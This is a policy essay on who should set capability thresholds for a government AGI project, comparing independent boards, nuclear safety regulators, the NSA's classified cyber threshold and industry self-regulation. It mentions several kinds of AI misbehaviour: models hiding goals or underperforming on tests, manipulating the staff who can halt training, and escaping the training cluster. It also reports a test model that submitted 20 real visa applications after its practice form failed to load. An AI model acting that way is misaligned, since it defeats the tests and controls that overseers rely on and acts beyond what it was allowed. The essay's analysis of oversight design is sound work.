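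The checkpoints are stricter than a rule that stops work at 50 tasks, because the builders would need a safety case even if the model scored 20. Hastings-Woodhouse wants this because a model may recognize when it is being tested and deliberately do badly or hide its goals, which would make a low score falsely reassuring. The first checkpoint also comes before a model exists to test, so the board would have to judge the plan, the planned amount of computation and the results from earlier models.

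Between checkpoints, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run through a designated colleague, who would be kept away from the model so that the model could not manipulate them. A longer pause would need approval from more senior people. If they could not settle the matter, the board would decide whether to resume.

Hastings-Woodhouse would let a simple majority make decisions that carry less risk and are easy to reverse, such as changes to reporting requirements. This seems too lax. If three members raised the reporting level from 30 tasks to 45, they could reverse the decision later, but by then a model might have passed both 45 and 50 without warning. A simple majority should be able to tighten a reporting requirement, but loosening one should take a supermajority.

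The board would also decide how much risk is acceptable. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the federal standard requires reactor designs to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years, and that no comparable figure exists for AI. The board could set different limits for different dangers, tolerating less risk of an irreversible loss of control than of a concentration of power.

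This board would hold three of the five powers over a threshold: setting the number, ruling on the results, and deciding on changes or exceptions. It would also help choose the tests, most of which the builders would run. That is a lot of authority for a few people. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board to technical safety and leave other officials to decide how to use the technology against rivals or when to negotiate with them. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that the line is blurry, because members who fear that China will get ahead may accept more risk without noticing.

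Hastings-Woodhouse also doubts that anyone will be able to make a watertight safety case for very advanced models by the time the project can train them, and so expects pauses. A board that applied its own standard honestly might delay the project for years. The president, the armed forces and the contractors would all press the board to relent, so its legal powers would matter a great deal.

### Advice at the weapons plants, orders at the power plants

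The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974 and gave the regulation of civilian reactors to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The weapons plants had no comparable outside overseer. By the end of the Cold War, secrecy and the drive to maximize production had seriously harmed plant workers and nearby communities, according to the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026). Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in 1988, but gave it much weaker powers than the NRC.

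| | DNFSB | NRC | Hastings-Woodhouse's AGI board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversees | Energy Department weapons sites | Civilian reactors and nuclear materials | One government AGI project |
| Writes binding rules | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can stop work | No | Yes | Yes |
| Main tool | Public recommendations | Licenses, orders and fines | Votes at checkpoints |

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has about 110 staff for roughly 100 facilities at ten sites, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). The staff can inspect and investigate, and the board publishes its recommendations so that the energy secretary cannot ignore them unnoticed. The secretary has 45 days to accept or reject a recommendation in whole or in part, and another 90 days after accepting it to submit a plan, according to the board's *About Board Recommendations*.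 If the secretary rejects any part of a recommendation, the board must reaffirm or revise it, but the secretary still makes the final decision.

The department has rarely rejected a recommendation outright. The one clear case in the public record came in September 2019, when it refused a recommendation on the safety of plants in South Carolina that handle tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in warheads. Savannah River Site Watch, a campaign group, called it the department's first rejection. In a notice in the Federal Register (2020), the department called its answer a "full non-acceptance" and said it was already doing enough.

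The Department of Energy has partly rejected the board's recommendations several times. Conway (1996), then the board's chairman, addressed an early case in *Board Response to the DOE's Partial Acceptance of Recommendation 95-2*. According to a notice on Justia (2011), the board considered that the department had rejected one part of its advice on a waste treatment plant. The department's *Report on the Secretary of Energy's Final Decision and Reasoning* (2021) concerns a recommendation on nuclear safety rules that the department had accepted only in part.

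These low numbers are weaker evidence of the board's influence than they seem, because the department can accept advice without acting on it. DNFSB (2026) complained in a letter to Energy Secretary Chris Wright that by April 2026 the department had stopped responding about work it had promised under its plan for those safety rules. After the tritium rejection, the board had settled for a yearly progress report, but the one due that month did not arrive.

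The DNFSB has lacked a quorum since January 2025, when it fell to two members, one fewer than it needs. Patricia Lee has been its only member since October 2025, and her term ends in October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) noted that Lee was still alone in July 2026, and in November the Arms Control Association was still criticizing the White House for nominating too few people. In January 2026, after a year without a quorum, the board lost the power to hold hearings and to issue formal recommendations, its main tool. The problem predates the current administration. GAO found that the board had not had all five members since 2017 and had also lacked a quorum from October 2023 to July 2024.

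The department has also cut off much of the board's information, though the law requires it to give "prompt and unfettered access". In early 2026, it ended the board's access to databases at its Nevada site and to weekly reports from a weapons plant in Tennessee. It also paused its cooperation with a review of electrical testers used on nuclear explosives in Texas while it considered whether the subject was within the board's jurisdiction. Some officials argued that they did not have to answer a board without a quorum. In a July report to Congress, the board called its access problems the most significant in its history (DNFSB, 2026). It has also stopped posting its inspectors' weekly reports while it and the department review sensitive information, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get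 full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) covered the Nevada dispute in late November.

All this happened while the department was trying to produce weapons parts faster. Before then, by the board's own account, the department had granted most requests without hesitation for about three decades. An advisory body can apparently do well when the builder is willing to listen, but an AGI board would matter most when the builder was in a hurry. An AGI statute should therefore treat a loss of access as a failed checkpoint, so the project could not train a new model until its overseers regained access to the old one.

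The NRC can force operators to comply. In 1987, it ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. It also has authority over the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility that builds its own reactors. The utility shut down all five of its operating reactors in 1985 because of safety problems and had to satisfy the NRC before it could restart them. One reactor, at Browns Ferry in Alabama, stayed off until 2007.

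A federal regulator can hold back a federal builder for a very long time. But the utility could get electricity from other plants, and it was not racing a foreign power. Congress has never given the NRC general authority over the nuclear weapons plants, where the pressure to produce is greatest. An AGI board with binding powers would be closer to the NRC in law but would work in conditions more like the DNFSB's.

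### What 166 experts thought in 2024

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked specialists who should set thresholds. They invited 379 people, of whom 268 belonged to a network of AI policy experts run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and 111 were AI researchers outside that network. Between mid-September and mid-October 2024, 166 took part. Participants could rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) and could skip any of them. About 127 responded to the statements on who should decide.

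Respondents clearly rejected letting companies alone set thresholds (average score −1.43) and mildly disagreed with leaving it to governments alone (−0.42). Of the five arrangements, they most favored panels of stakeholders. They were more united about what can go wrong, and the statement that conflicts of interest make it hard to set and apply thresholds scored 1.54. When asked what should happen after a model crosses a red line, they preferred telling an independent public body to telling the government or the company's own board.

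In this survey, companies built the models. Respondents did not have to consider a government that builds AGI itself, so the −0.42 is weak evidence of how they would rate one that set its own limits. Their reason for distrusting companies seems to apply to such a government too, since it would also have a stake in the result. If so, the more relevant score may be −1.43. But this is an inference, and some respondents might trust officials more than executives because officials would not own shares in the project.

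The statement about governments also groups together very different bodies, since a threshold set by Congress, the Pentagon or an independent board would count as set "solely by governments". The preference for notifying an independent public body suggests that respondents cared about the difference, though being told of a breach is a much smaller role than setting the threshold. Schuett and colleagues warn that people interpreted key terms differently, and that the questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. The survey also measured only what specialists prefer, so it cannot show whether an independent board would hold to its thresholds under pressure.

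### A president who can fire the board

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court made independent boards much easier for a president to control. President Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, despite a law that allowed removal only for specific causes. The Court ruled six to three for Trump and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected such officials (Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the commission "unquestionably exercises executive power", so the president must control it.

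A board that can stop a government program almost certainly exercises executive power. Congress could write long terms and protection from dismissal into the statute, but after *Trump v. Slaughter* a president could probably ignore the protection. Roberts accepted that some offices created by Congress do not carry executive power, and mentioned the Federal Reserve, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). On the same day, the Court ruled against Trump over the firing of a Federal Reserve governor. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes that ruling as narrow. The Federal Reserve also benefits from a history of national banks going back to the 1790s, which a new board with a veto over a defense project would lack.

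Presidents also have quieter means of control. In February 2025, Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their major regulations to the White House for review, and told their staff to follow the president's and the attorney general's interpretation of the law. In May, another order told the NRC to rewrite its regulations, decide on new reactors within 18 months and reconsider its radiation standards. Trump fired one of the NRC's commissioners the following month. A year later, the NRC proposed new rules on nuclear materials to get technology into use faster (Edwards, 2026, *Proposed NRC Rule Seeks to Accelerate Nuclear Energy Tech Deployment*). Some of those changes may be sensible, since critics had long called the NRC too slow, but they came after orders from a president who wanted more reactors, and an AGI board could get similar orders.

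A president can also leave seats empty. Schumer (2026), the Senate Democratic leader, named the DNFSB in a letter about bipartisan bodies where Trump had failed to fill positions. Vacancies on the board leave the Energy Department freer, because it does not need the board's approval to keep working.

Checkpoints could reverse the effect. Suppose the statute required yes votes from four of the board's five seats, even when some were vacant. If the president fired two members for voting no, the remaining three could not approve anything. New members would need Senate confirmation, and the federal law on temporary appointments does not let a president appoint acting members to most independent boards. The last two members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board each waited more than a year between nomination and confirmation. A president who wanted the project to move would therefore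 have good reason to keep the members who voted no and try to persuade them.

The protection would be weaker if the president's party controlled the Senate, which could confirm four loyal members within weeks. Requiring relevant expertise or a list of candidates from the National Academies would make that somewhat harder. A president might also order the project to continue without a vote. That would break the law, but the board could do nothing about it, and Congress would have to respond by cutting off the project's funding.

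#### How much Congress may hand over

Congress may give an agency broad power as long as the law contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency's decisions. The Supreme Court has only twice struck down federal laws for lacking one, both times in 1935. In June 2025, it voted six to three to uphold a program that lets the Federal Communications Commission decide how much phone companies must pay toward service for poor and rural customers. A law that required an AGI board to keep the risk of catastrophe below a stated level would probably pass the same test.

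Congress would still need to say explicitly in the statute that the board may stop training, and for how long. In 2022, the Supreme Court ruled that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it decides a question of vast economic and political importance, and halting an AGI program would surely be one. Since 2024, judges have also stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes.

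Congress could not give the final decision on thresholds to a private organization. Courts have long objected to laws that let private groups bind others, though they allow an agency to take private advice if the agency makes the final decision. A nonprofit or one of the licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act could write the 100 research tasks for an AGI board, but a government official would have to adopt them.

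Congress could keep the president from firing some experts by having them work for Congress. Roberts wrote that it may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", as quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*. GAO already works this way, and the president cannot fire its head, who serves a 15-year term. But in 1986 the Court ruled that Congress may not give executive decisions to an official whom only Congress can remove. Such an office could therefore test the project's models and report the scores, but it could not order a halt. Congress would have to do that itself, for example by refusing to fund the next stage.

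Congress could create a board with binding powers whose members the president can fire, or a body that is better protected from the president but can only provide information. It could also create both, with some duplication. A president who replaced the board would then still have to explain the scores that the other body had sent to Congress.

### Where the experts would come from

The board would need people who understand the most advanced models, hold high security clearances and have no stake in the companies that build them. Few people meet all three conditions. Much of the expertise is in the AI companies, and Hastings-Woodhouse expects that a centralized project might draft many or even most of their employees. Board members who came from those companies would then be judging their former colleagues' work.

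Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting board members from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, from nonprofits such as METR, Redwood Research and FAR AI, and from the offices that test military technology. METR evaluates what advanced models can do, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both commissioned it to test theirs. The board would need that experience, but it also means that even the independent groups have worked with the companies.

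Members would need to understand catastrophic risk as well as machine learning. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey in which most of 111 AI experts had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk. The experts who knew those concepts tended to think the danger was greater. They may be more worried because they understand the problem better, or they may have studied it because they were already worried. Either way, a board chosen for its knowledge of catastrophic risk would probably lean toward caution, and the project's leaders would say that Congress had stacked the board against them. Congress could respond by adding members who have long experience of safety in other fields, such as reactors or aircraft, and no established position on AI.

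The shortage is real, but an AGI board would need few people. The DNFSB has about 70 technical staff to oversee ten sites, and an AGI board would oversee one project. JASON, a group of several dozen academic scientists who hold clearances and keep their university jobs, has studied secret problems for the Pentagon since 1960. Congress could require board members and senior staff to sell their shares in AI companies and bar them from working for the project's contractors for a few years after they leave. It would probably have to pay them well above normal federal salaries. Background checks can take many months, so recruitment would have to start well before the first training run.

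A board of good experts can still function poorly. In 2018, outside reviewers blamed many of the DNFSB's problems on what GAO called a "divisive and dysfunctional relationship" among its members. Staff engagement and satisfaction scored about 39 out of 100 in 2017, though the score had recovered to 70 by 2024. If an AGI board needed four of its five votes to approve a model, two members who disliked the chair could block one that everyone considered safe.

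### Who decides how much danger is acceptable

Expertise cannot settle how much danger the public should bear, so a board of experts is a questionable choice to decide it. Hastings-Woodhouse supports a separate team for estimating risk, citing a 1983 National Research Council report that warned that officials who weigh costs and benefits may distort the estimates to suit their decisions. The council did not want entirely separate staffs, because the two groups might stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes of AGI justify the separation, but would still let an unelected board decide which risks to accept.

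Nuclear regulation offers some precedent for letting an independent technical body set thresholds. Federal law requires nuclear plants to provide "adequate protection" and leaves the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to define it. In 1986, the NRC decided that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to a neighbor's risk of dying soon after an accident of any kind. Congress never voted on the figure, and few people outside the industry have heard of it. But a reactor accident mostly harms one region, and the public already had some idea of how dangerous reactors were. A choice about AGI could affect everybody, including people in other countries.

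The experts in the 2024 survey may not be the best judges of this objection. Schuett and colleagues gave them nine ways to justify risk thresholds, and the experts ranked people's preferences last and expert opinion considerably higher.

A better arrangement would have Congress choose the acceptable risk and the board turn it into a capability threshold. Suppose Congress allows at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint. The board estimates that a model able to complete 50 research tasks has a 1 in 100 chance of trying to copy itself out of the cluster, and that the cluster's defenses would fail to stop 1 attempt in 50. If every escape counts as a catastrophe, the risk is 1 in 5,000, twice the limit. The model could not pass the checkpoint until engineers showed that the defenses would fail no more than once in 100 attempts. Congress would also need a limit for the whole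 program, because 20 checkpoints at 1 in 10,000 each would add up to a risk of about 1 in 500.

Nobody knows how to measure the chance that a model will try to escape, and Hastings-Woodhouse admits that there are no well-established methods for forecasting AI catastrophes. One member of the board might say 1 in 100 and another 1 in 10,000, and whichever figure the board adopted would determine whether work continued. The board would be making a political choice that looked like a technical one. Congress could narrow the board's discretion by saying what to do when the experts disagree. For instance, it could require the project to pause if any credible estimate exceeds the limit. This would lead to many pauses, and the board would still decide which estimates were credible, but legislators would have made the basic choice between delaying the project and accepting more danger.

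### Why the testers should not also be the regulator

Letting an existing testing institute set the thresholds would be the obvious step for a government that already had a good one, but it could mean giving the institute a new regulatory role. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, has insisted that it is not a regulator. The American center that Hastings-Woodhouse mentions belongs to a standards agency with no regulatory role.

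One reason not to give the technical body enforcement powers is that companies speak more freely to scientists who cannot punish them. An engineer may informally show a visiting tester a strange result, but would call a lawyer before showing it to someone who could shut down the project. This matters less in a state project, where Congress can require access by law, but it still matters, because the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) had a legal right to access and still lost much of it. Informal help from engineers would be very useful to outside testers, especially in noticing dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

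Testing institutes can also lose their scientific independence once their results have automatic consequences. If a score of 50 stops a multibillion-dollar program, the program's leaders will contest every task, and testers may start to avoid methods they would have to defend for months. An institute that has approved a model also has a reason not to look hard for signs that the approval was a mistake. Congress recognized this problem in aviation. In 1974, it made the National Transportation Safety Board fully independent of the department that includes the aviation regulator, so that crash investigators could criticize the regulator's decisions.

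The argument for combining the two jobs is that regulators who do not run tests can lose touch with the technology and may set thresholds that no test can measure. An AGI board could avoid much of this by having its own technical staff watch the tests and repeat a few of them. The testers would report what they found, and the board would decide how to respond. If a model passed 50 tasks only after several tries, the testers would report its scores with and without repeated attempts to the board and to Congress. The board would have to announce before the test which score would count.

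## Thresholds set by the project's own leadership

The engineers who train a model see its scores before any board or committee does. They are also the most likely to know whether a jump from 38 to 52 completed tasks reflects a real gain in ability or a mistake in the test. If the project's leaders set the thresholds, they could act on that knowledge the same day and quickly replace a threshold that measures the wrong thing. The leaders would also be accountable for the result, because the president could fire them.

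Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a project run this way in *Situational Awareness* (2024), where he predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the period when AI speeds up AI research to be "more like running a war than launching a product". He thought the companies lacked a "sane chain of command" for decisions such as delaying the next training run to get safety right. He did not say who should set capability thresholds, but anyone who accepts his comparison with war would probably leave them to the project's leaders.

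### How far speed and secrecy support the leaders

Waiting for outsiders could be dangerous. If a model crossed the threshold and training continued until a board met a week later, the model would go through nearly a quarter of a 29-day training run in that time.

The executive branch can act quickly. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. Congress was still considering bills on how to test such models at the time.

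The need for speed shows only that leaders should be able to stop work at once, which few people would dispute. Raising a threshold is rarely urgent, because the model does not become more capable while work is paused for others to check the evidence. An exception would be a large cyberattack in which the armed forces needed a model above the threshold to defend the country's networks. A narrow emergency power would cover that case without giving the director control of the threshold.

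Being close to the evidence also helps only if somebody looks at it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August 2026, and Anthropic disclosed them in October. Either the company's staff noticed the filings in May and failed to prevent a repeat in August, or they missed them in May despite being closest to the model.

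The argument from secrecy is stronger. Suppose the project published a rule that work stops when a model can break into a particular kind of control system. Foreign governments would learn what the project expected its models to do soon and which systems to protect. The rule could also show a rival how long a pause was likely to last.

An outside board could help set secret thresholds if its members held the same clearances as the project's staff. Members of the congressional intelligence committees already receive secret reports on covert operations. If nobody outside the project knew the thresholds, a director could raise one without outsiders noticing.

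### One person who answers for safety

When several bodies share a decision, each can assume that another will catch any mistakes. A director who alone approved the next training run could not blame a board for a disaster. Someone also has to weigh the danger of continuing against the danger of falling behind. The director would have to consider both, while a board with authority only over safety may ignore the danger of falling behind.

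The best precedent for leaving safety to the builder is the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program, which Admiral Hyman Rickover ran for more than three decades. A 1982 executive order, which Congress later wrote into law, makes a single director responsible for the design, construction, operation and safety of the Navy's reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not license them. The Navy reports no reactor accidents in the more than 70 years since its first nuclear submarine went to sea.

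The director's term lasts eight years, twice as long as a president's, so a director who allows a shortcut may well still be in charge when it causes trouble. The program also trains the crews who run the reactors and hears about small faults long before they become large. These are good reasons to think one organization can both build something dangerous and keep it safe.

An AGI project would have fewer of these advantages. Engineers understand reactors much better than anyone understands AI models, and the Navy can learn from many similar reactors over decades. Keeping a submarine in port for an extra month does the Navy little harm. The director of an AGI project would be blamed immediately for a delay, but the harm from a wrong approval might not appear for years. If that harm were an irreversible loss of control, nobody would be able to hold the director responsible.

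### The NSA's classified threshold

The nearest working example of a threshold set inside the executive branch applies to companies' models. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. It also required them to determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

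The order assigns the work to the Treasury secretary, the secretary of war and the homeland security secretary. The secretary of war acts through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government systems. The homeland security secretary acts through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. The three secretaries must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department's standards agency.

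Under the executive order, the NSA director makes the final determination after consulting the cyber director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and other officials from the Department of War. Read literally, the order lets the director decide where the threshold lies. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, interprets it as giving the director the final say on whether a given model has crossed the threshold. In practice, the director probably does both. The other officials can give advice, but the order does not require any of them to agree.

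| Power over the threshold | Who holds it under the order |
|---|---|
| Setting it | The NSA director, after consulting others |
| Choosing the test | Treasury, the NSA and CISA, after consulting others |
| Running the test | No single agency named |
| Ruling on the result | The NSA director, after consulting others |
| Changing or waiving it | No procedure stated |

A company whose model crosses the threshold can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps select. The company doesn't have to stop work, and the order rules out using this section to create a licensing or approval requirement.

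#### The administration's reasons

The administration wanted to prepare for AI-powered hacking without slowing down American companies. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* connects the order to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model that could find thousands of unknown software flaws faster than defenders could fix them. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days of access. Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, called the change to 30 days a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases.

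There is also a sound reason to classify the test, since, as Hickok explains, adversaries who saw it could work out which kinds of attack the government can detect. Choosing the NSA makes some sense too, because few other public bodies have as much experience attacking and defending computer systems.

#### What the public cannot see

On August 4, AI companies met officials at the White House and agreed to the voluntary framework that the order called for. The administration decided not to publish it, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). The public does not know the thresholds, which models they cover or who the trusted partners are. The framework reportedly covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that have "state-of-the-art" abilities and present a national security risk. Nolan's source, who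 was familiar with the briefing, said officials had not clearly defined either criterion.

Companies were reportedly told to submit models that were almost ready for release instead of early versions. That would be far too late for a state project, where the worst dangers could arise during training or internal use. The reported limit on company employees' access to the model during the review would be more useful, because it would restrict at least some internal use while the government looked for problems.

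Critics object to the secrecy for different reasons. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, wrote that a company can decline to join the program but cannot decline the label, and cannot see or contest the test that determines it. Hickok points out that the order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress, gives the Government Accountability Office no role and prevents the public from getting the criteria through freedom of information requests. Nolan also quotes Representative Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, who argued that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

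Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, feared that officials were creating a licensing system in secret. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, complained that a rulebook known only to technology companies could not protect the public. Neither side can show that it is right while the framework is secret.

Twenty-eight groups, from Americans for Prosperity to Public Citizen, asked Trump on September 9 to release the framework. Their letter accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold some parts (Americans for Responsible Innovation et al., 2026). That seems the right compromise. The government could keep the test questions secret while publishing who makes the decision, how a company can challenge it and how often the threshold has changed.

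#### Judging someone else's model

The order is a limited guide to a government AGI project because the NSA judges models that companies built. If the director calls a model dangerous, the NSA doesn't have to pause its own program or explain a missed deadline to the president. The government may also gain early access to the model, so officials have some reason to set a low threshold that covers more models. A project head would have the opposite incentive, because every model over the threshold would stop the head's own work.

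The NSA is not a neutral judge either. On June 5, three days after signing the order, Trump issued a national security memorandum telling defense and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff, as the Congressional Research Service notes. The NSA is therefore among the agencies that both judge these models and want to use them. In a state project, the same agencies might also build them.

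### Companies that police themselves

Since September 2026, the administration has mostly asked AI companies to manage their own risks. Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI, on September 29. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

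1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behavior during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

None of the four layers sets a capability level at which a company must stop. The accord also creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight to succeed.

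On December 3, the White House published a schedule for the companies' commitments. Each company will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, the companies should have minimum internal standards in place and aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the commitments are still voluntary and that the auditors' work has no deadline.

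The Super Intelligence Force, the task force that negotiated these dates, adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI. The period ends in mid-February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the group commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological risks and "model control and accountability". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

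After Anthropic's disclosure in October, the task force told companies to report incidents immediately. Within days it gave the job of designing a reporting process to Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War. If he held a similar role in a government AGI project, warnings about its models would go to an official whose main job is to develop new military technology.

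#### A self-regulatory body

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a more formal version of self-regulation, through a body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded organization that supervises American stockbrokers. AI companies would pay for the body, but its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of the open-source community. It would test models and choose the capability benchmarks that determine which count as "frontier", according to Fortune (2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA, would reportedly oversee it. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the plan (Claims Journal, 2026).

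Supporters again point to the speed of AI development. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) contends that frontier AI "moves on a different clock" than ordinary federal rulemaking. In October, Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief AI officer, predicted that task force chair Jay Clayton would probably give the companies implicit approval for a self-regulatory body. Clayton oversaw FINRA when he led the Securities and Exchange Commission. By early December, there was no public sign that the administration had set up such a body.

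Nguyen warned in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that nobody will trust the six companies if they define safety, decide what to measure and choose who judges them. He wants government laboratories, public-interest groups and companies that use AI to join the body and advise on its standards. If the body ignored their advice, they could complain publicly or appeal to a government overseer.

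FINRA's model would be hard to copy inside a government AGI project. FINRA has thousands of member firms, which have reason to watch each other because they can lose business when another firm cheats customers. A single national project would have no domestic competitors to watch it. It could hire an outside auditor, but a government department has no independent board of directors to receive the auditor's report. If the report went to the president, it would stay in the same chain of command. Sending it to Congress would let people outside the project check its work, but then the project's leaders would no longer control the thresholds alone.

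### Whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere

The Manhattan Project's leaders had to judge a danger to the whole world by themselves. In July 1942, Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of physicists in Berkeley, California, to work out how an atomic bomb would behave. Edward Teller suggested that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse together. If fusion heated the air faster than the air lost energy as radiation, the reaction could spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone. Hydrogen in the oceans might fuse in a similar way.

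Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, the physicist overseeing the bomb research. They agreed that the group had to find the answer. Hans Bethe, another of the Berkeley physicists, soon concluded that the air would lose energy too quickly for the reaction to spread.

Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, set out the calculation in a secret report dated August 1946, a year after the first nuclear test. They used pessimistic assumptions about how readily nitrogen would fuse, and still found that energy losses exceeded the gains. But they added that the argument was complex and lacked good experimental data, so further work was "highly desirable". People inside the project had raised the question, answered it and decided the answer was good enough. The public had no say, and few members of Congress knew the project existed.

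In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview in which Compton appeared to describe a risk threshold. According to Buck, he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, but the calculated chance was slightly lower. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million risk amounts to an expected loss of roughly 7,000 lives, not counting future generations.

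Bethe rejected this account, writing in 1976 that the physicists' calculations had shown ignition to be impossible, rather than just improbable. Compton's 1956 memoir also fits poorly with Buck's version. In it, he wrote that accepting Nazi rule would be better than risking the end of humanity, and that nobody should build the bombs without a firm conclusion that they could not ignite the air or the sea. Buck may have misunderstood him, or he may have used the figure loosely to express his confidence. No known wartime document records a limit of three in a million.

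Historians therefore cannot tell whether the project kept to its limit, or even whether it had one. They could compare the calculations with a figure if Compton had written one down in 1942 and given it to someone outside the project.

The physicists were right about the atmosphere, but in 1954 scientists from Los Alamos badly underestimated the yield of a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll. They expected about 6 megatons, but the bomb yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

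The 1942 decision was also easier than many that an AGI project would face. The government had not yet spent most of the Manhattan Project's eventual cost of roughly $2 billion. Physicists could at least calculate how hot nitrogen behaves, while nobody can calculate in that way whether a new model will try to escape. The leaders of an AGI project might also reach this question late, when stopping would mean abandoning a model they had already paid for.

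### When the leaders could safely decide

Letting the project's leaders set the thresholds would be safe only if they stood to lose at least as much from a wrong approval as from a missed deadline. An eight-year term, like that of the Navy's director of nuclear propulsion, would help, as would making someone else responsible for the schedule. The leaders would also need reliable tests that revealed danger early enough to act on it. If a model could hide its abilities, their better access to the evidence would give them false confidence.

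The project's leaders would have to write down the threshold and the test conditions before they knew which model would reach the threshold, and outsiders with security clearances would have to see every score and every change. Otherwise, outsiders could not tell a justified revision from the kind of loosening that company policies might lead them to expect. They would need to be able to warn Congress without the project's permission, but they would not need a veto.

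Recent events suggest that outside testing can quickly lose its independence. In June 2026, Hickok noted reports that the administration had asked the Commerce Department's testing center to stop publishing its assessments of models. By November, officials at the center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Those testers were examining companies' models, and the White House would have more reason to want control over what they reported if it were running the project itself.

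Finally, the president would have to be willing to accept a pause. Even a cautious director with good tests and a written threshold could not keep the project paused for long if the president wanted it to continue, because the president could appoint someone else. A director should always have the power to stop a training run immediately, but letting the director also decide whether to restart it would be safe only if the president accepted that the director might refuse.

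## Whether builders raise their thresholds as capabilities approach them

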